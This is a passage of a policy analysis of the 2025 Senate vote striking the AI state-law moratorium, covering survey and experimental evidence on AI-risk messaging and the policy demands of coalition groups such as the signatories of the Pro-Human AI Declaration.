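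Davis may have accomplished more with Trump. He told the Associated Press that he had texted the president and advised him to stay neutral (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). Cruz said Trump had privately called the deal "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists expected a public endorsement at 1 am, but Trump never gave one. But he may simply have cared more about getting his tax bill by 4 July than about one provision in it.

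Without Bannon and Davis, Blackburn might still have withdrawn, but Trump would have been more likely to endorse the deal and win back wavering Republicans. The two men also made it safer for her to defy her party's leaders. She announced in August that she was running for governor of Tennessee, and War Room's audience votes in Republican primaries.

Child-safety groups probably had more influence on Blackburn herself. *Marsha Blackburn* (Chow, 2025) attributes her reversal to loud criticism, especially from people working on children's online safety. On Monday, Common Sense Media opposed the new language and said the senators had written it without the group's input, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Megan Garcia and other bereaved parents had written to Congress the week before. If these groups had welcomed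 the exemptions, Blackburn could have presented the deal as a victory for children, and she would probably have stood by it.

They took a risk by opposing it, since Cruz's goodwill mattered to their own bill. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn's reversal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the Kids Online Safety Act (*What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy*, 2025).

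Blackburn's other reason to object was Nashville's music industry. In a letter of 30 June, Songwriters of North America (2025) urged senators to oppose the moratorium, arguing that state laws were often songwriters' only immediate defence against AI that clones their voices and styles. Without the musicians' opposition, Blackburn would still have been worried about the moratorium's effect on children. But Cruz would have had an easier time with the rest of his party, because Graham and Lummis had expressed doubts about the ELVIS Act and copyright.

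State officials helped build opposition to the moratorium before the vote. On 18 June Blackburn and Cantwell held an online discussion with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Twelve days later the two senators sponsored the winning amendment. Letters from 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors made it respectable for Republicans to oppose the moratorium, but they can't explain Blackburn's reversal, because she made her deal two days after the governors wrote. State officials contributed more through the laws themselves, since Blackburn would have had much less to defend if Tennessee had never passed the ELVIS Act.

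Four Republicans could not have defeated the moratorium without nearly all of the Democrats. But the Democrats opposed it before, during and after the deal, so their votes don't explain the timing. The industry may have helped to unite them. A consultant advising the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that putting it in Trump's bill made it harder for national Democrats to speak against AI regulation, as Nancy Pelosi had done in the fight over California's SB 1047.

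AI safety organisations worked both publicly and privately. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbied Congress, and its white paper *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) examined which state laws were at risk, including many on consumers, children and deepfakes. The Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements on Newsmax and Fox News streaming to remind conservatives that Cruz himself had been alarmed about AI "going rogue".

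Their most important contribution was probably Arnold and Bullock's analysis. Transformer reports that advocacy groups passed it on to Senate leaders on Monday. ARI made the same argument about the ELVIS Act that day, and Cantwell's office quoted the analysis when announcing her amendment. Blackburn later said there were "problems with the language", which is what the lawyers had argued. This doesn't prove that she read their work, and consumer groups with their own lawyers would probably have found the flaw eventually. But the Senate voted only 30 hours after the analysis appeared, so even a half-day delay in finding the flaw might have saved Cruz's deal.

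Van Beek, whose organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had lobbied against the moratorium, told Nguyen that events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described. He is more believable because he was giving up credit the institute might have claimed. But an AI safety group that wants conservative allies has good reason to flatter them.

### Did the vote show new messengers overcoming EA stigma?

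The view that new messengers won this fight, and that advocates with ties to effective altruism (EA) would have lost it, combines three claims. There is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

There is good evidence that the new messengers helped defeat the moratorium. Blackburn justified her reversal by citing children, artists and conservatives, and advocates for all three had pressed her to change course. The best counterargument is that she needed little persuading because she had opposed the moratorium from the start, and that Cruz made mistakes. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that his broadband condition backfired because it let opponents warn states that they could lose the whole $42 billion. But Blackburn accepted a deal on Sunday and rejected it on Monday, and pressure from these groups is the most likely reason.

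The claim that EA-linked advocates could not have won is much weaker, though some evidence supports it. They had no voters in Tennessee and nothing to offer Blackburn, a Republican who was about to run for governor. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the White House was annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against the moratorium. The main accounts of Blackburn's reversal do not mention Dario Amodei's *New York Times* article, which called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

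But EA-linked advocates also took part. ARI has a funding tie to EA, and the Institute for Law and AI grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group with roots in EA. Cantwell's office willingly quoted the institute. When Cruz listed the moratorium's opponents on the Senate floor, he named China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", as Brown and O'Brien reported. Their account of his list does not mention EA. So there is little sign that stigma held anyone back in this fight. The EA-linked groups' main weakness was their small membership, which a better reputation would not have fixed.

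The claim that AI safety won also has some support. States remained free to regulate catastrophic risk, and Chow gives Blackburn much of the credit for New York's RAISE Act and similar proposals in California. A few opponents did talk about advanced AI. Greene, for example, said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Mowshowitz presumes that worries about catastrophe had a large influence in the background, though he heard almost nobody express them.

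The terms Blackburn accepted are strong evidence against this claim. Neither her two-year proposal nor the five-year deal made an exception for new state laws on catastrophic risk. Transformer calls the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and thinks a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. That is a sensible guess, because a moratorium that narrow would have left the ELVIS Act and child-safety laws alone. Blackburn would have had little reason to oppose it, and its opponents would have struggled to find four Republicans to join them.

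AI safety also gained less from the vote than Chow suggests. Under the last Senate version, California and New York could have turned down their shares of the $500 million and enforced any frontier AI laws they passed.

AI safety groups were not necessarily wrong to join the campaign. Mowshowitz argues that opponents of a bad bill can fairly use every argument against it, even those that aren't their main concern, but that supporters of a good bill need to stress the reasons that actually matter. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, thought the harder question for the wider coalition was what it did want. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*.

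In June 2026, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would override some state AI laws in exchange for White House support for the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks and a federal law protecting people's likenesses, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). She had accepted a similar trade on 29 June 2025, and gave it up only when it looked as though it would not protect Tennessee's children and musicians.

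## Do different messengers and frames change people's minds?

Warnings about AI catastrophe make people more worried, at least while they are taking a survey, but there is little evidence that it matters who gives the warning. No published experiment appears to have presented the same warning about catastrophic risk from different speakers and compared how Republicans and Democrats responded. None appears to have told people that a speaker had ties to effective altruism (EA), either. The best evidence that trusted conservatives can persuade other conservatives comes from research on climate change messaging.

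### Why the speaker might matter

Most people can't check a claim about superintelligence themselves, so they have to judge the person making it. They can consider that person's expertise, such as Geoffrey Hinton's in neural networks. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that a message about what climate scientists agree on also shapes what people think of the scientists. If so, the 2023 statement on extinction may have affected opinions of its signatories as well as of AI.

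A speaker from the audience's own community may be more persuasive than an expert. University of Florida's *The Messenger Is the Message* describes research in which more conservative and more religious people tended to put more trust in religious leaders, neighbours and co-workers on solutions to climate change. Scientists and politicians can seem like outsiders who don't share the community's values, so a pastor may persuade an evangelical congregation more easily than a professor would. But people don't always need a speaker who resembles them. Travis M.'s *Study Report* for the website Clearer Thinking, based on a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025, found that women were slightly more worried about AI than men, although most of the best-known people warning about it are men.

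Listeners may also believe someone who has something to lose by speaking, as Hinton did when he left Google. AI executives who warn about their own products ought to benefit from this too, but a suspicious listener may think they are advertising how powerful the products are, or want rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,690 adults in which 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

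Researchers have studied these effects with methods that measure different things. In a trust poll, people say whom they would believe, though they may not know until they hear the person speak. In a message test, people compare several messages and say which they prefer, but even the preferred message may not change anyone's mind. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to groups by chance, give each group a different message or speaker, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes large groups roughly alike, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the message or speaker.

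### Whom people say they trust

The Future of Life Institute published the most detailed trust poll on AI safety in October 2025. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The most trusted sources of guidance included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. In the Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69% named researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most, while AI companies and their leaders scored much lower.

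One in five adults trusted nobody. The proportion was higher among conservatives (29%) and Republican women (31%), so the people whom conservative messengers hope to reach are among the least trusting. It was also higher, at 30%, among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. They may be worried enough to support limits on AI without trusting anyone who campaigns for those limits.

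The poll can't show whether those people would dismiss a pastor they have known for years. Campaigners can also learn little from it about which researcher to send, since "AI researchers" includes both Hinton and Yann LeCun, who disagree about catastrophic risk.

ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes other polls, in which the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. Respondents trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. They might not distrust a scientist who warns about those consequences, but the surveys can't confirm this because they covered AI scientists as a group.

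An older survey also offers some support for using military messengers. In an Oxford survey of 2,000 Americans described in Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019), 49% trusted the US military to build AI and 50% trusted university researchers to. But people who trust the military to build a technology won't necessarily believe a retired admiral who wants to prohibit it.

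### How many people still need persuading?

Most Americans already say they want rules for AI, so a new messenger has few opponents of regulation to convert. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered, including no regulation and a ban. The institute called the differences between the parties negligible. It campaigns for AI regulation, but it presented most of the options alongside the strongest objection to each.

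Travis M.'s survey similarly found that political views did not predict how worried people were overall, based on 403 participants' ratings of their concern about 16 possible problems. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, though. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. The AP-NORC poll, however, found a partisan gap over whether AI is developing too fast.

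Salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others, is a bigger problem. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants stronger AI policy, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Americans still ranked AI far below the cost of living in October 2026. A messenger might therefore do more good by persuading people who already want AI rules to care more about the issue.

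### Jobs and children against extinction

Seismic then tested which messages might make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high rating.

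Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and even people without children ranked them second. Existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth of six in their results for people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about extinction scored low, but messages about weapons of mass destruction, another catastrophic risk, did moderately well overall and appealed most to Trump voters and older people. An AI safety group that wants to reach conservatives could start with engineered pandemics rather than chatbots.

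Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages are weak because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test didn't measure any of these possible explanations. The team also notes that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news spread of suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a concrete story can draw attention, but it doesn't show what kind of regulation people were looking for.

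The ranking has two weaknesses as a guide to campaigning. The message ranked last can still alarm people who had never thought about its subject. Choosing a message in a survey is also easier than acting on it. People in Seismic's focus groups cared about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Billionaires' warnings and a real break-in

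Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggested that conservatives need an example before they will take catastrophic risk seriously. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

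In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm says the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect".

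Conservatives may well distrust technology executives, but this test can't establish that. Engagious replaced a speaker with an event, so conservatives might have been just as unmoved by a warning from three pastors who offered no example. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Its summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of any effect.

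A more useful finding comes from the July round alone, in which participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in the firm's script include federal testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch". Conservatives liked specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation". If that holds outside these groups, advocates may not need to persuade people of the risk of extinction before asking for a law that reduces it.

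The groups also heard a script that argued for rapid AI development and made large promises about health, food and the economy. They found it weak, but some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics such as Deborah Raji feared that talk of extinction would crowd out concern about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons.

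Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. They then asked participants whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

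The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
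| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Seriousness of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people about a quarter of a point more worried about existential harm on a five-point scale. The best evidence that they distracted people from immediate harms comes from the second experiment, where how seriously people took those harms fell by 0.42. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

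Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with Seismic's, because people can find job losses more compelling than extinction and still become more worried about extinction when they read about it. Seismic's ranking is more useful to a campaigner who can afford only one advertisement. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence on whether scientists should keep quiet about extinction to avoid hurting other causes, and they suggest that scientists don't need to.

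The experiments do less to address Raji's worry about Congress. A legislature has limited time and money, so it might neglect discrimination even if no voter does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly argues that the experiments don't show what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

### Longer warnings

Longer texts can also change opinions in a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little effect. They also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms.

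After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning that the data were that many times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. Opinions almost certainly changed, but the Bayes factor doesn't measure by how much. The evidence on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI, the fear AI safety advocates most want to convey, was inconclusive.

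Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. That could be awkward for advocates who mainly ask for more testing. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the difference in questions may explain some of the fall. They also measured the fall without subtracting any change in a group that read something else.

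The Harvard survey shows how a live audience responded to Nate Soares, who has close ties to the rationalist community. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk on why superintelligence could kill everyone, discussed counterarguments with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions. About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after.

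Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate. Estimates moved by an average of 12 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, compared with 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

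Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The attendees had also chosen to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were unlikely to be hostile to its author. The survey had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with a talk they had just heard. The survey shows that an EA-adjacent speaker can move interested newcomers, but it didn't measure how a sceptical church or a Republican committee would respond.

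Specialists may be harder to persuade. Field randomly gave each of the researchers and engineers in his survey either an ordinary news article about AI or a text by Stuart Russell, by the computer scientist Bill Joy or by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He found no clear effect on their views, but with fewer than 30 people per text, he could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

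### Experiments that changed the speaker

The closest test of messengers on AI concerns AI's environmental effects. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read that AI was either good or bad for the environment, according to either a scientist or a journalist, and the fifth read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

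The rating depended heavily on the message and hardly at all on the speaker. Good news raised it by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist, while bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. The speaker mattered for only one of the many outcomes, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and one such result can easily occur by chance when researchers test that many.

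Bad news also increased support for environmental regulation of AI companies, but only by about 5 points on the same 200-point range. Information may therefore change what people believe about a problem much more than it changes what they want governments to do about it.

This is good evidence that a scientist isn't automatically more persuasive than a journalist. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, which made the experiment a weak test of expertise. It didn't test shared identity or stigma, because neither speaker belonged to a political party or a church, or had a reputation like EA's.

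*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports another experiment, in which about 1,600 people were given a message in favour of a policy. Some were told, truthfully, that an AI model had written it, some were told that a policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The AI label didn't make the message less persuasive, though it might be expected to arouse suspicion. Suspicion of a source may therefore matter less than campaigners assume when readers have an argument in front of them. But nobody in the experiment was trying to turn readers against the source, as David Sacks and the White House have tried to do with EA.

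*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes a study with 4,451 participants in which researchers told people about deceptive uses of AI by either Democrats or Republicans, then asked them about several subjects, including a moratorium on AI. The study came close to testing party loyalty, but it varied who misused AI rather than who warned about it.

### Republican messengers on climate change

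The strongest evidence that shared identity helps persuade people comes from outside AI. Matthew Goldberg of Yale and three colleagues ran online advertisements for a month in two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's second and Georgia's seventh. According to Grist, an advertising company aimed them at conservatives in selected ZIP codes who had middling views on climate change. The Journalist's Resource's *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views* describes the speakers, who included evangelicals and retired members of the military.

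The researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts before and after the campaign. Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, and many became convinced that human activity was the cause, according to *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021). The result is respectable because people saw the advertisements in ordinary life and could ignore them, whereas participants in most of the AI experiments were paid to read the messages.

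The campaign still can't show how much the speakers contributed. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* explains that the researchers both chose speakers whom conservatives might trust and tailored the messages to conservative values. A Democrat reading the same script might have done nearly as well or failed completely. The Journalist's Resource notes that Goldberg and his colleagues also warn that changes in belief don't always lead to support for policies.

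This approach may have less to gain on AI, because opinion is much less divided by party. When Goldberg ran his campaign, 22% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats wanted global warming to be a high priority for the government, so there were many Republicans to win over. Conservative messengers could become more valuable on AI if attacks on EA lead Republican voters to see AI safety as a left-wing cause.

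A conservative frame doesn't guarantee success either. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) tested messages that presented climate change as a matter of national security, human rights or the environment. It found no overall effect, and some evidence that such frames could make Republicans consider climate policy less important. Seismic's result for Trump voters suggests that national-security arguments may work better for AI, but advocates should test them before relying on them.

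### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle much of this with methods they already use. They would write one short warning about frontier AI that asks for one policy, such as mandatory testing before release, and randomly attribute the same text to an evangelical pastor, a retired general, a university scientist, an AI executive, an employee of an AI safety nonprofit, or nobody. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* instead removed the names from public figures' statements about AI, which tests the words without the speaker.

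The experiment would also need to vary what participants learn about the speaker's funding. One group would learn nothing about it, a second would learn that an EA donor pays for the speaker's work, and a third would learn that a wealthy donor with no link to EA does. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell distrust of EA from distrust of rich donors in general. Since so few Americans know what EA is, some participants should read a short description of it by a critic and others one by a supporter. Researchers could also tell some participants about the EA funding only after they had read the warning, to test whether hiding it does more damage than disclosing it at the start.

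The sample should contain equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. It should also separate Republicans who support Trump from those who don't. Psychologists did this in 2015 for *Processing political misinformation*, when they attributed statements either to Trump or to nobody. Afterwards, participants would say whether they support the policy despite the best argument against it, and where they rank AI among other issues. They would also get the chance to write to their member of Congress, and would answer the same questions again a month later.

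Such a study would have to be large. The plan for the experiment on AI labels called for about 500 people per label to detect a difference of three points on a 100-point scale. On the same assumptions, comparing two speakers would take about 1,000 people. Testing whether the gap between those speakers is three points wider among Republicans than among Democrats would take about 4,000, and each extra speaker would add about 2,000.

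Even then, the results would cover only the public, whereas EA stigma has mostly been found among officials, staffers and journalists. Surveys of these groups are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials. There are too few congressional aides for an experiment with thousands of participants, but each aide could judge many pairs of invented briefings in which the speaker, policy and funder vary at random. If aides rated EA-funded speakers lower than speakers funded by other wealthy donors, advocates would have a strong reason to find new funders as well as new messengers.

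## Do the new allies want the same policies?

The new allies want only some of the same policies. Parents' groups, populist conservatives, unions and opponents of data centres all want outside oversight of AI companies. Many also signed a March 2026 declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. But their own demands mostly concern children, jobs, electricity bills or the powers of the states, and there is no record of the declaration's signatories uniting behind a bill to reduce catastrophic risk.

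### What each group asks for

The table compares demands that five kinds of advocate made in 2026. The AI safety row uses a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies sent to Senate leaders on 16 September. The parents' row uses Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a June letter that Parents RISE! and ParentsTogether Action signed with unions and consumer groups. The conservative row combines Humans First's May letter to Trump, the demands of its bus tour and its support for a Florida chatbot bill.

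The union row comes from a statement that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the country's largest union federation, attached to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The row for data-centre opponents uses Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition by a campaign called Action Now. Only 86 people had signed it, so it doesn't show how common its position is. The last row gives the declaration's own terms. A dash means the subject is not among the main demands.

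| Group | Frontier testing | Incident reporting | Liability | Chatbot rules for minors | Limits on data centres | Halt to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Compulsory independent audits | — | — | Worth passing, but not part of the minimum | — | — |
| Parents' groups | Congress should consider audit rules | — | Enforcement by state attorneys general | States must stay free to pass them | — | — |
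| Populist conservatives | Government approval before release | — | — | Parental permission for companion chatbots | Local control, protection from higher bills | — |
| Unions | "Transparency and accountability" in general | — | — | — | — | Support only the "spirit" of the declaration |
| Data-centre opponents | Review by a federal regulator | — | — | — | Pause on new and expanded sites | Ban |
| Signatories of the declaration | Review of highly autonomous systems, mental-health tests for chatbots | Causes of harm must be traceable | Yes, with criminal penalties for some executives | No emotional manipulation of children | — | Until it is safe and the public agrees |

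Nearly everyone wants some kind of testing or review, but for different things. AI safety groups want to test whether a model could escape human control or carry out cyberattacks. The declaration's section on children and families calls for testing chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, asked House Democrats for compulsory bias testing. One law could require all of these tests, but a legislator could also pass a law requiring only one and claim to have delivered AI testing.

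AI safety groups also moderate their demands when they write with others. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, yet it signed the September letter, which doesn't mention a prohibition. The signatories complained that companies had not been open about losing control of unreleased models, but they didn't explicitly ask for compulsory incident reports. They called their list the minimum they would expect from a federal law.

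### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The declaration came out of a meeting that the Future of Life Institute held in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. About 90 people attended. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. The institute left out the AI industry because one of its directors, Emilia Javorsky, had seen companies dominate similar events. The guests listed on the event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, though neither organisation is on the institute's list of endorsers.

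The guests agreed on almost everything. Nguyen reports that 94% of them approved even the least popular principle. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but the institute chose the guests, and about a dozen of those on the event page worked for it. According to Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, the institute's Anthony Aguirre opened the meeting by warning of a "race to replace" people and asked for a declaration by the end. The phrase also appears in the preamble, which the institute wrote.

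Signing the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* doesn't commit anyone to much, because signatories agree only with "the spirit" of its principles. They range from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, and from the Congress of Christian Leaders to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not, and Nguyen's article carries a correction on this point.

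By late November 2026 the declaration had 908 individual signatories and 313 endorsing organisations. The second figure overstates its organisational support, because the institute's list of endorsers includes many tiny businesses and names some organisations twice.

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles, but the final text has 33. A draft listed "Capability Honesty" twice, which probably explains the difference. The next table sorts the 33 by what they would do about catastrophic risk.

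| Effect on catastrophic risk | Number | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | Human control, meaningful human control, no superintelligence race, off-switch, no reckless architectures, independent oversight |
| Possible, depending on how legislators write the rule | 8 | Capability honesty, avoiding societal lock-in, no liability shield, developer liability, personal liability, independent safety standards, no regulatory capture, failure transparency |
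| Little or none | 19 | Principles on monopolies, shared prosperity, family, childhood, addiction, labelling, privacy, liberty, AI personhood and professional duties |

The six direct principles are demanding. "No reckless architectures", for example, would bar companies from designing AI that copies itself, resists shutdown or improves itself without human involvement. That would rule out the feedback loop that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned about in September.

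The declaration gives misuse much less attention. Its signatories want to stop AI systems from controlling weapons of mass destruction, but none of its principles specifically addresses a model that helps a person build one. It doesn't mention data centres, although they became the main issue for some of its conservative supporters.

The principles on catastrophic risk are popular with voters in their own right. In the poll of 1,004 likely voters that accompanied the declaration, 83% agreed that powerful AI must have an off-switch and 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence for now. By comparison, 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment (Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026)). But respondents could agree with every principle without having to choose between them, so the poll doesn't show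 which ones they would give up in a negotiation.

Some signatories made their priorities clear when they signed. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added eight policies of its own, none of which concerns superintelligence. They include stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research. Project Liberty Institute, which promotes user control of data, said the liability provisions needed more work before they could become policy.

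### Did the signatories lobby together?

Different groups of signatories signed at least four joint letters after March 2026, but none of the letters supported a specific bill.

In April the Tech Oversight Project (2026) asked Democrats in Congress to disavow the support of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives. Humans First and Parents RISE! both signed the request, so the left and the right acted together, but only against a shared opponent.

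Another letter that spring, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), asked for federal rules on AI in the workplace. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped lead it. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed it, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter went to Congress. The signatories discussed discrimination, privacy and job security, but not loss of control.

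The June letter in the first table did concern a particular bill, the Great American AI Act, which its signatories wanted to stop. More than 130 organisations signed, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). They acknowledged that the bill contained useful rules for frontier developers, but thought these were not worth a three-year block on state laws. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, but not the Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Institute for Family Studies or Humans First.

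The September letter came closest to the aims of AI safety. Its signatories told the Senate that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and treated chatbot rules for children as secondary. They included the Institute for Family Studies, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, none of which originally worked on extinction risk.

But the teachers' union, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Parents RISE! and Humans First did not sign the letter, even though AI safety groups had supported the Tech Institute's own letter about workers. This is weak evidence of disagreement, since organisers may not have asked them or a board may not have met in time. The letter was meant to influence a Senate draft, but work on the draft stalled within two weeks, so the letter never became a campaign for a finished bill.

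It has been easier to recruit organisations to oppose a policy than to support one. When Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill, more than 250 groups signed Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* opposing it. Each had a current or future state law to protect, and they didn't have to agree on what Congress should do instead.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

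In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that AI safety groups should not try to build a popular movement. He notes that most people who want AI regulation want it for reasons other than fear of losing control of AI, so organisers would have to recruit them through worries about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. He expects this to cause several problems.

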